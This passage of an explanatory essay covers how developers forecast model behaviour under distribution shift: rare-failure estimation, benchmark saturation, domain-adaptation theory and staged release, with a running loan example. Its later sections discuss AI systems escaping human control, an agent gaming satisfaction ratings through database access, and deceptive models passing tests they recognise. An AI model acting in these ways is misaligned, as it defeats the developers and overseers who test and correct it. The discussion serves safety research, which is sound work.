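If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would miss it about nine times out of ten. If the released model had 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about 10 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations. If a million simulated conversations contain no failure, the developer can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in a million.

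The audit may miss a new kind of misbehaviour that appears only once. When Williams and colleagues audited the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed they would find any new kind that occurred at least 10 times. A kind that occurs in 0.003% of conversations would appear about 20 times in that sample, and almost certainly at least 10. They found none, which supports the claim that no new kind was that common, provided their assumption holds. OpenAI puts the limit of its forecasts at about one in 200,000 messages.

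Researchers can study rarer failures without simulating every conversation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the fact that a prompt can produce 999 harmless replies and then a harmful one. Researchers estimate the probability of a harmful reply for each prompt in a small sample, measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts, and extrapolate. If p is the highest probability, −ln p roughly follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose p is 0.03% for the riskiest of 100 prompts (−ln p = 8) and 1.8% for the riskiest of 10,000 (−ln p = 4). Here −ln p halved when the number of prompts grew a hundredfold. If that continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have −ln p = 2, or a probability of about 14%.

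Importance sampling makes the failures themselves more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers create an unsafe version of the model, sample replies y from it, and weight each harmful reply by

P(y | safe model)/P(y | unsafe version).

The lender used this weighting for its self-employed borrowers. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in 10 and the average weight of those replies is 1/100,000, the estimated rate for the safe model is one in a million. A few thousand samples could then replace many millions, as long as the weights don't vary too much.

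In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure the failure rate in blends where failures are common and extrapolate to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small model, this took 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. A commenter on the post imagines a model whose usual insult is "buffoon", while its unsafe version usually says "numbskull". Blending in more of the unsafe version makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extrapolation gives the wrong rate for insults. Importance sampling can fail similarly, because it will almost never sample a reply that the unsafe version almost never gives.

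All of these methods also need a prompt that can trigger the failure. If a failure occurs only when people use a feature that the old model didn't have, no weighting of old conversations will reveal it. OpenAI therefore still relies on red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail, for failures with severe consequences.

### Estimating ability from questions that every model gets right

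Developers also need to forecast what a new model can do, but old tests become less useful for this as models improve. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, examines whether the way a model reaches a correct answer still shows how capable it is.

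The researchers recreated the problem with past models. They treated a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous six months had all answered it correctly. They tried to predict how well each new model would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only its correct answers to the saturated ones. The method therefore works only once the new model exists, because the developer must run the model on the old test and keep its transcripts, the full records of its reasoning and actions.

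In the most successful version, a language model reads two transcripts that both reach the correct answer and guesses which came from the more capable model. One transcript might go straight to the fault in a program, while the other tries several repairs first. Comparisons between older models, whose ability on the harder questions is known, show how its guesses translate into differences in ability. Comparing the new model with older ones then places it on the same scale.

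For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this gave an average squared error of 0.26, 5.3 times lower than the baseline's 1.37. Because the errors are squared, the typical error fell by a factor of about 2.3, from 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability. If a model has an even chance of answering a typical question correctly, overstating its ability by 0.5 would raise the predicted chance to about 62%.

| Field | Baseline, squared error | Comparing transcripts |
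|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The baseline assumes that every new model is as able as the average older one. New models are usually better, so a forecaster who extended the trend would probably beat the baseline too. In coding, the models' average ability rose by about 1.2 units in one half-year and 1.0 in the next. That rise alone would account for more than half of the baseline's error. The comparison therefore shows that the transcripts contain information about ability, but not how much they add to a trend line.

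The gain was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where transcripts record many actions. When the researchers backtested the method on earlier half-years in mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases.

The largest failure came in early 2025, with the first models that reason at length before answering. The older models used for calibration didn't do this. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three new models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability the method underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was only part of the cause.

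Increasing ability alone doesn't explain the failure either, because in the main tests the error didn't grow as new models moved further beyond the best older one. The relationship between how a model solves easy problems and how well it does on hard ones seems to have changed in 2025. This is concept shift again, and the judge had no reasoning models to learn the new relationship from. A developer that relied on the method would have underestimated its new models just when their abilities jumped.

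## What held-out data cannot show about new situations

More transcripts from older models wouldn't have prevented the errors on reasoning models, and every test on held-out data has the same limit.

1. A test on sampled cases gives evidence about other cases that arise in the same way.
2. A genuinely new case differs from all the sampled cases in some respect that may affect the outcome.
3. If that respect never varied in the past data, nobody can learn its effect from those data alone.
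4. A forecast for the new case therefore needs an assumption from outside the data about whether that respect matters, and how.

Many forecasts about new situations are reliable, but they depend on an assumption as well as a test score. People can examine that assumption and sometimes check it.

### Two loan models that agree on every past case

Suppose all the lender's past loans ran for three years at 6% interest. Model A predicts default if the loan is more than 30% of the borrower's yearly income. Model B predicts default if the monthly payment is more than about 10.95% of monthly income. On these terms, the monthly payment is always 3.04% of the loan, so the two models make the same forecast for every past borrower.

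The lender then raises its rate to 12%, which raises the monthly payment to 3.32% of the loan. A borrower who earns $3,000 a month and borrows $10,400 now pays $345 a month instead of $316. Model A still predicts repayment, because the loan is 29% of yearly income. Model B now predicts default, because the payment rose from 10.5% to 11.5% of monthly income. The models disagree about every loan between 27.5% and 30% of yearly income.

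Neither out-of-time testing nor group analysis could have distinguished the models beforehand. They made the same errors in every year, region and subgroup, and any check of their stated confidence on past loans would have given the same result for both. Most people would trust Model B because they know that households repay loans out of monthly income, which the lender's file doesn't show. They could still be wrong. If most defaults come from job losses, and large loans attract people with insecure jobs, Model A might do better at 12%.

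The philosopher Nelson Goodman called the general problem the new riddle of induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined an object as grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules lead to different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date.

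Goodman argued that whether "green" is a simpler idea than "grue" depends on vocabulary. If "bleen" means the reverse of "grue", someone who grew up with those two words would have to mention a date to define "green". He thought that we prefer "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions. For the lender, the vocabulary is the set of columns in its file. Model B is the simpler rule if the file has a column for the monthly payment, and Model A is simpler if it has only the size of the loan. The lender's choice is also harder than Goodman's, because nobody believes that emeralds are grue, while both loan models are reasonable.

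### Impossibility theorems

Computer scientists have proved versions of this argument. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied an algorithm that receives labelled cases from an old distribution P and unlabelled cases from a new distribution Q. The lender is in this position when it has old loans with outcomes and new applications without them. They considered three assumptions that might make learning possible:

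- **Covariate shift:** P(y | x) is the same in both distributions.
- **Similar features:** the distance d = 2 × max |P(A) − Q(A)| is small. Here A ranges over the sets of cases on which two of the allowed classifiers disagree.
- **A shared good classifier:** the quantity λ = min [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)] is small. Here h ranges over the allowed classifiers, and R_P and R_Q are its error rates on old and new cases.

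The second and third assumptions are enough together. For every allowed classifier h,

|R_Q(h) − R_P(h)| ≤ λ + d,

so a classifier that does well on old cases also does well on new ones. The impossibility theorems apply when one of these two assumptions is missing. Even if covariate shift and the other assumption both hold, every algorithm has some case on which its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This remains true for any amount of data, and even if the allowed classifiers are simple cutoffs on one feature.

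The proof resembles Goodman's riddle. Suppose that every past borrower happened to have an odd income in dollars and repaid, and that every new applicant has an even income. In one world all the new applicants repay, and in another they all default. As in Garg and colleagues' argument about estimating accuracy, the available data are the same in both worlds, so a model makes the same forecasts in both. Each forecast is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the model's two error rates add up to 1, and at least one is 1/2 or more.

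Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because old and new borrowers have no incomes in common. The features are also similar, since any wide range of incomes contains about as many odd numbers as even ones. The example seems absurd only because we already know that it doesn't matter whether an income is odd or even, but the algorithm isn't given that information.

These worst-case results establish that every algorithm has a bad case, but not that bad cases are common, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that learning across distributions clearly works in practice. The theorems also stop applying once the algorithm has labels from the new distribution. In practice, the lender can estimate d from the new applications but not λ, because λ includes the error on loans whose outcomes are still unknown.

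Ben-David and colleagues also constructed two cases in which reweighting old data has opposite effects. In a lending version, borrowers repaid the smallest 85% of past loans, defaulted on the next 10%, and repaid the largest 5% because those loans had guarantors. The lender's file doesn't record guarantors, and its model can use only one loan-size cutoff, predicting repayment below it and default above it. The best cutoff, at the 85th percentile, misclassifies only the largest 5% of loans.

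A new branch then receives only requests as large as that top 5%. The original model predicts default for all of them. If the lender reweights its old loans to match the new requests, only the largest loans count, and a model trained on them predicts repayment for all the new requests. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero if the new borrowers also have guarantors and repay, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have no guarantors and default. The second case is a concept shift, so the lender can't detect it from the applications alone.

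Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved that even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new distributions relate, the total number of cases needed to adapt a model to new conditions can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. In some settings, though, most of the cases needed can be unlabelled ones from the new conditions, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

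### Models that differ only by a random seed

Ordinary training also produces models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable.

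To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers of the same design on the same ImageNet photographs. They varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

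The 56-point fall in average accuracy reflects how hard pixelated images are for this kind of model. Underspecification appears in the second column, where the spread grows 24-fold. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and by about 11 points on pixelated ones. A developer with only the ordinary scores couldn't tell whether its model was one of the better or worse ones on pixelated images.

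*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes similar results in medicine. Models for detecting eye disease varied more across seeds on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than their ordinary scores suggested. Models for skin conditions had stable overall accuracy but varied on particular skin types. The seed also affected how much models for predicting kidney injury relied on signs of how the hospital operates rather than on the patient's physiology. This is also a risk for the sepsis models in Hendel's audits, where the timing of measurements accounted for most of the score.

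A developer can measure underspecification by training the same model with 10 seeds and comparing the results on unfamiliar data. A wide spread means that the model's behaviour on that data depends on the random seed. A narrow spread is weaker evidence of safety because all 10 models can share a mistake, as the members of an ensemble can. For example, ten copies of Model A would all make the same mistake about loans at 12%.

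### When using the model changes the outcome

Some effects appear only once people use the model. Stanford MS&E 125 gives the example of a hospital that introduces sepsis alerts. Doctors treat flagged patients earlier, so fewer of them develop sepsis, and the model then looks worse than it did in validation.

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 flagged patients would develop sepsis without an alert, and that early treatment prevents half of these cases. The hospital's records will contain only 150 cases, so the share of correct alerts seems to fall from 30% to 15%. A model that had become worse could produce the same records. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new model would give patients like these a fairly low risk score.

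The hospital can tell the difference by hiding the alerts for a random half of the flagged patients. Among 500 patients with hidden alerts, about 150 would develop sepsis, and among 500 with visible alerts, about 75. The rate in the first group would show that the model is as accurate as before. The difference between the groups would measure the benefit of the alerts, which is 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5. Held-out data from before the alerts could not measure that benefit.

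Hiding a useful alert may harm patients, so the hospital might prefer to introduce the alerts ward by ward in random order. It can then compare wards with and without alerts on the same dates, which keeps a bad flu season from distorting the result. The estimate will be less precise, however, because the number of wards limits the sample, as the number of regions did for the lender.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In an example the Stanford course cites from the writer Cathy O'Neil, a low credit score leads lenders to refuse a loan, so the applicant builds up no credit history and the score stays low. The course also introduces performative prediction, a theory that Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020. In this theory, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ)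 would return the same θ.

A stable model can still cause harm. Suppose the lender charges more to groups with a higher forecast risk, and the higher payments cause defaults, so that a group's default rate is 10% plus half of the forecast rate. A forecast of 10% then leads to a default rate of 15%. The lender retrains its model and forecasts 15%, and the default rate rises to 17.5%. After several more rounds, both the forecast and the default rate settle at 20%. The forecasts are now perfectly calibrated and an out-of-time test would show no problem, even though the lender's pricing causes half of the defaults.

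The lender could discover this by charging some borrowers a standard rate set without regard to the forecast. A random trial could also help it choose between Models A and B. Among 400 applicants whose loans are between 27.5% and 30% of their yearly income, it could offer a randomly chosen half an interest rate of 6% and the other half 12%. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second defaulted, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to show that the higher payments affect defaults.

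A small trial can't measure every kind of feedback, though. Applicants won't buy Oxford shoes to satisfy a rule that affects 200 people, but they might if every lender adopted it.

### Actions that nobody can safely test

Making a few hundred loans at 12% is a cheap experiment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, considers one that could do far more harm. He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a real chance to escape human control. The developer needs to know that the system would refuse that chance, but the only direct test is to offer it. If the system accepts, the developer may be unable to correct the mistake. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

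AI safety researchers call a wider version of this the context-change problem. A developer observes a system while it is weak or closely supervised, and wants to predict how it will behave when it is powerful or unsupervised. The prediction can fail even if the system never deceives anyone. Suppose a developer rewards a customer-service agent for high satisfaction ratings, and at first the agent can raise its ratings only by helping people. Its record fits both "help customers" and "raise the ratings", much as the past loans fit both models. If the agent later gets access to the ratings database, the two goals lead to different actions.

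Deception would make the record even less informative. A fraudster can repay 10 small loans on time to qualify for a large one, and those repayments look just like an honest borrower's. By Bayes' rule, passing a test changes the odds of deception as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | deceptive)/P(pass | honest).

If a deceptive system and an honest one would both always pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a million passed tests leave the odds of deception unchanged. If the deceptive system would fail one test in 1,000, independently each time, then 10,000 passes reduce those odds by a factor of about 22,000. Passing many behavioural tests is therefore strong evidence against deception only if a deceptive system would sometimes fail them. A developer can't assume that it would, because current models can often recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 did.

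A developer could give the system a fake chance to escape. Carlsmith thinks this may help but that developers can't count on it. A capable system may detect the deception, and some situations, such as a world transformed by new technology, are very hard to fake.

The AI developer has an advantage over the lender because it has the model whose behaviour it wants to predict. The lender can run both loan models on a new application, but it doesn't know how the borrower will behave. In principle, the developer could inspect the model's internal computation to find out which rule the model follows, just as anyone can read the rules of Models A and B. Carlsmith considers tools for doing this important, but he thinks researchers are still very far from understanding models completely enough to justify high confidence.

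### Why behaviour may still carry over

Some inferences to new situations are still stronger than others. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions requires only a modest assumption, because the skills overlap. Concluding that it reasons as well as a human expert requires much more support, because human reasoning also includes abilities such as common sense and adaptability. Similarly, success on 55 unseen ARC-AGI-3 games is better evidence about a 56th game than about office work.

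Carlsmith gives examples of sound inferences to untested situations, such as his confidence that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had it. This is consistent with the argument from premises, because his confidence presumably rests on much more than Bob's record. He knows a good deal about how people form friendships and what restrains them from murder. People have less knowledge of this kind about AI systems, though developers can run far more experiments on an AI system than anyone could on Bob.

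Another of his examples resembles a leave-one-group-out test. A developer trains an AI system to do its tasks without pressing a button that would give it more computing power. The system has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The developer can leave fans of three other teams out of training, then test whether the system presses the button when dealing with them. If it doesn't, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect a different result with Dolphins fans.

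That inference is strong because the new case differs from the old ones in the same way the withheld groups did. A dangerous option has no such comparison group, because every safe test lacks the feature that makes the option dangerous. Developers can study milder versions, such as how a system behaves after gaining a little more power, but Carlsmith warns that these may not capture everything that matters. He also advises developers to increase a system's abilities where it has no dangerous options, then test it again before giving it new options, rather than making both changes at once.

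*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues, more hopefully, that developers can reduce the number of situations that are new to a model. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks. If the training pictures contain forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork lies between familiar cases. A six-tined fork is outside the familiar range in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below is new in several. Adding a few unusual forks to the training pictures brings all of these closer to something familiar.

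For language models, the post proposes generating many scenarios about rare, high-stakes decisions. In one, a user argues that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. Developers would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the setting and length of the conversation. The post cites CAD2RL, a 2016 project, as evidence that this can work. In that project, varying the colours, lighting and furniture of a simulated world greatly helped a flying robot cope with the real one.

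The post offers no measurements on alignment, and its author doesn't expect broader training to be sufficient. Broader training could backfire if the developer trains a model to state goals that conflict with the rest of its training, since a model that reasons well might later reject them. It also helps only if it varies the condition that will change. Loans from 50 more regions would make a 63rd region less surprising, but if all those loans charged 6%, they would provide no information about what happens at 12%. A model might also treat a written scenario about escape differently from a real opportunity to escape.

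### What each reply assumes

Lenders and developers have several ways to supply the missing assumption, and each assumption needs its own check.

| Reply | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal knowledge | The causes behind past outcomes will still operate | Change the suspected cause at random, on a small scale |
| Varied environments | The new setting differs from the old ones as they differ from each other | Withhold each environment in turn |
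| Stress tests | The tests include the changes that will occur | Compare later failures with the list of tests |
| Abstention | The system can detect cases it would get wrong, and has a safe alternative | Measure errors on the unfamiliar cases that it accepts |
| Gradual release | Early cases resemble later ones, and early mistakes are reversible | Forecast each stage in advance and compare the outcomes |

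**Causal knowledge** favours Model B, because a higher payment leaves a borrower with less money each month. The lender's own records might support this if some past loans had run for four years. A longer loan has a lower monthly payment for the same amount, so the two models would have made different forecasts. But cautious borrowers might prefer longer loans, so a random trial is safer. Causal knowledge can also be correct but incomplete. At 12%, reliable borrowers may go to a competitor, leaving the lender with more defaults than either model predicts.

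**Varied environments** help separate causes from coincidences, because a relationship that holds in many settings is less likely to be an accident of one of them. The method fails if all the environments share the condition about to change, as the lender's 12 regions share the 6% rate.

Some developers instead train a network to produce features that have the same distribution in the old and new settings. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a model with such features has a low error on the old data but still fails on the new data. The lender would run this risk if it replaced each borrower's income with its rank within the region. Every region would then have the same distribution of ranks, but a middle-ranked borrower in a poor region might be much more likely to default than one in a rich region.

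Stress tests can show that a missing assumption matters. The lender can copy its past applications, change the rate to 12%, recalculate the payments and run both models. Without new outcomes, it can find that the models disagree about loans between 27.5% and 30% of yearly income. It still won't know which model is right, but it will know which loans to include in a trial. D'Amour and Heller emphasize that designing such tests takes expert knowledge of the setting, and that developers have to revise them as the world changes. For example, a lender that thinks only about interest rates won't test for a broker who coaches applicants to lie.

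**Abstention** means that the model passes unfamiliar cases to a person or takes some cautious default action. If the lender records the interest rate, a simple range check would flag every application at 12%, but if the rate isn't recorded, the check would flag nothing. Passing every flagged application to staff is reasonable on the first day, but they then have to decide every case and may have no experience of 12% loans either. The default action also has to be safe. Declining a loan protects the lender but may hurt the applicant, and an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files could leave them in a worse state than before it started. A system trying to deceive its developer also has no reason to ask for help.

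**Gradual release** replaces part of the assumption with new data. The lender could make 500 loans at 12% and wait a year. If about 10% of the borrowers defaulted, it would know the default rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. It could then train a model on both the old and new loans. The old loans would reduce random error, but they would add bias if borrowers behave differently at 12%. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010) derives the best weighting of the two samples, which depends on how much their distributions differ, the size of each sample and how complex the allowed models are.

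The first 500 borrowers may not resemble the next 50,000, especially if the lender starts with its best customers. The lender can reduce this problem by choosing the first borrowers at random from everyone who qualifies. Failures that occur once in 10,000 loans will probably not appear among the first 500, so the lender should expand in steps and keep comparing forecasts with outcomes.

AI developers can similarly give an agent more permissions a few at a time, first letting it read files, then edit copies, then edit the originals. This works for mistakes that people can notice and undo. But if the agent later gets a real opportunity to cause irreversible harm, the earlier stages won't have included one. Carlsmith thinks a safe result the first time would be meaningful evidence for the developer's methods. Each new kind of dangerous option after that would still be another first attempt.
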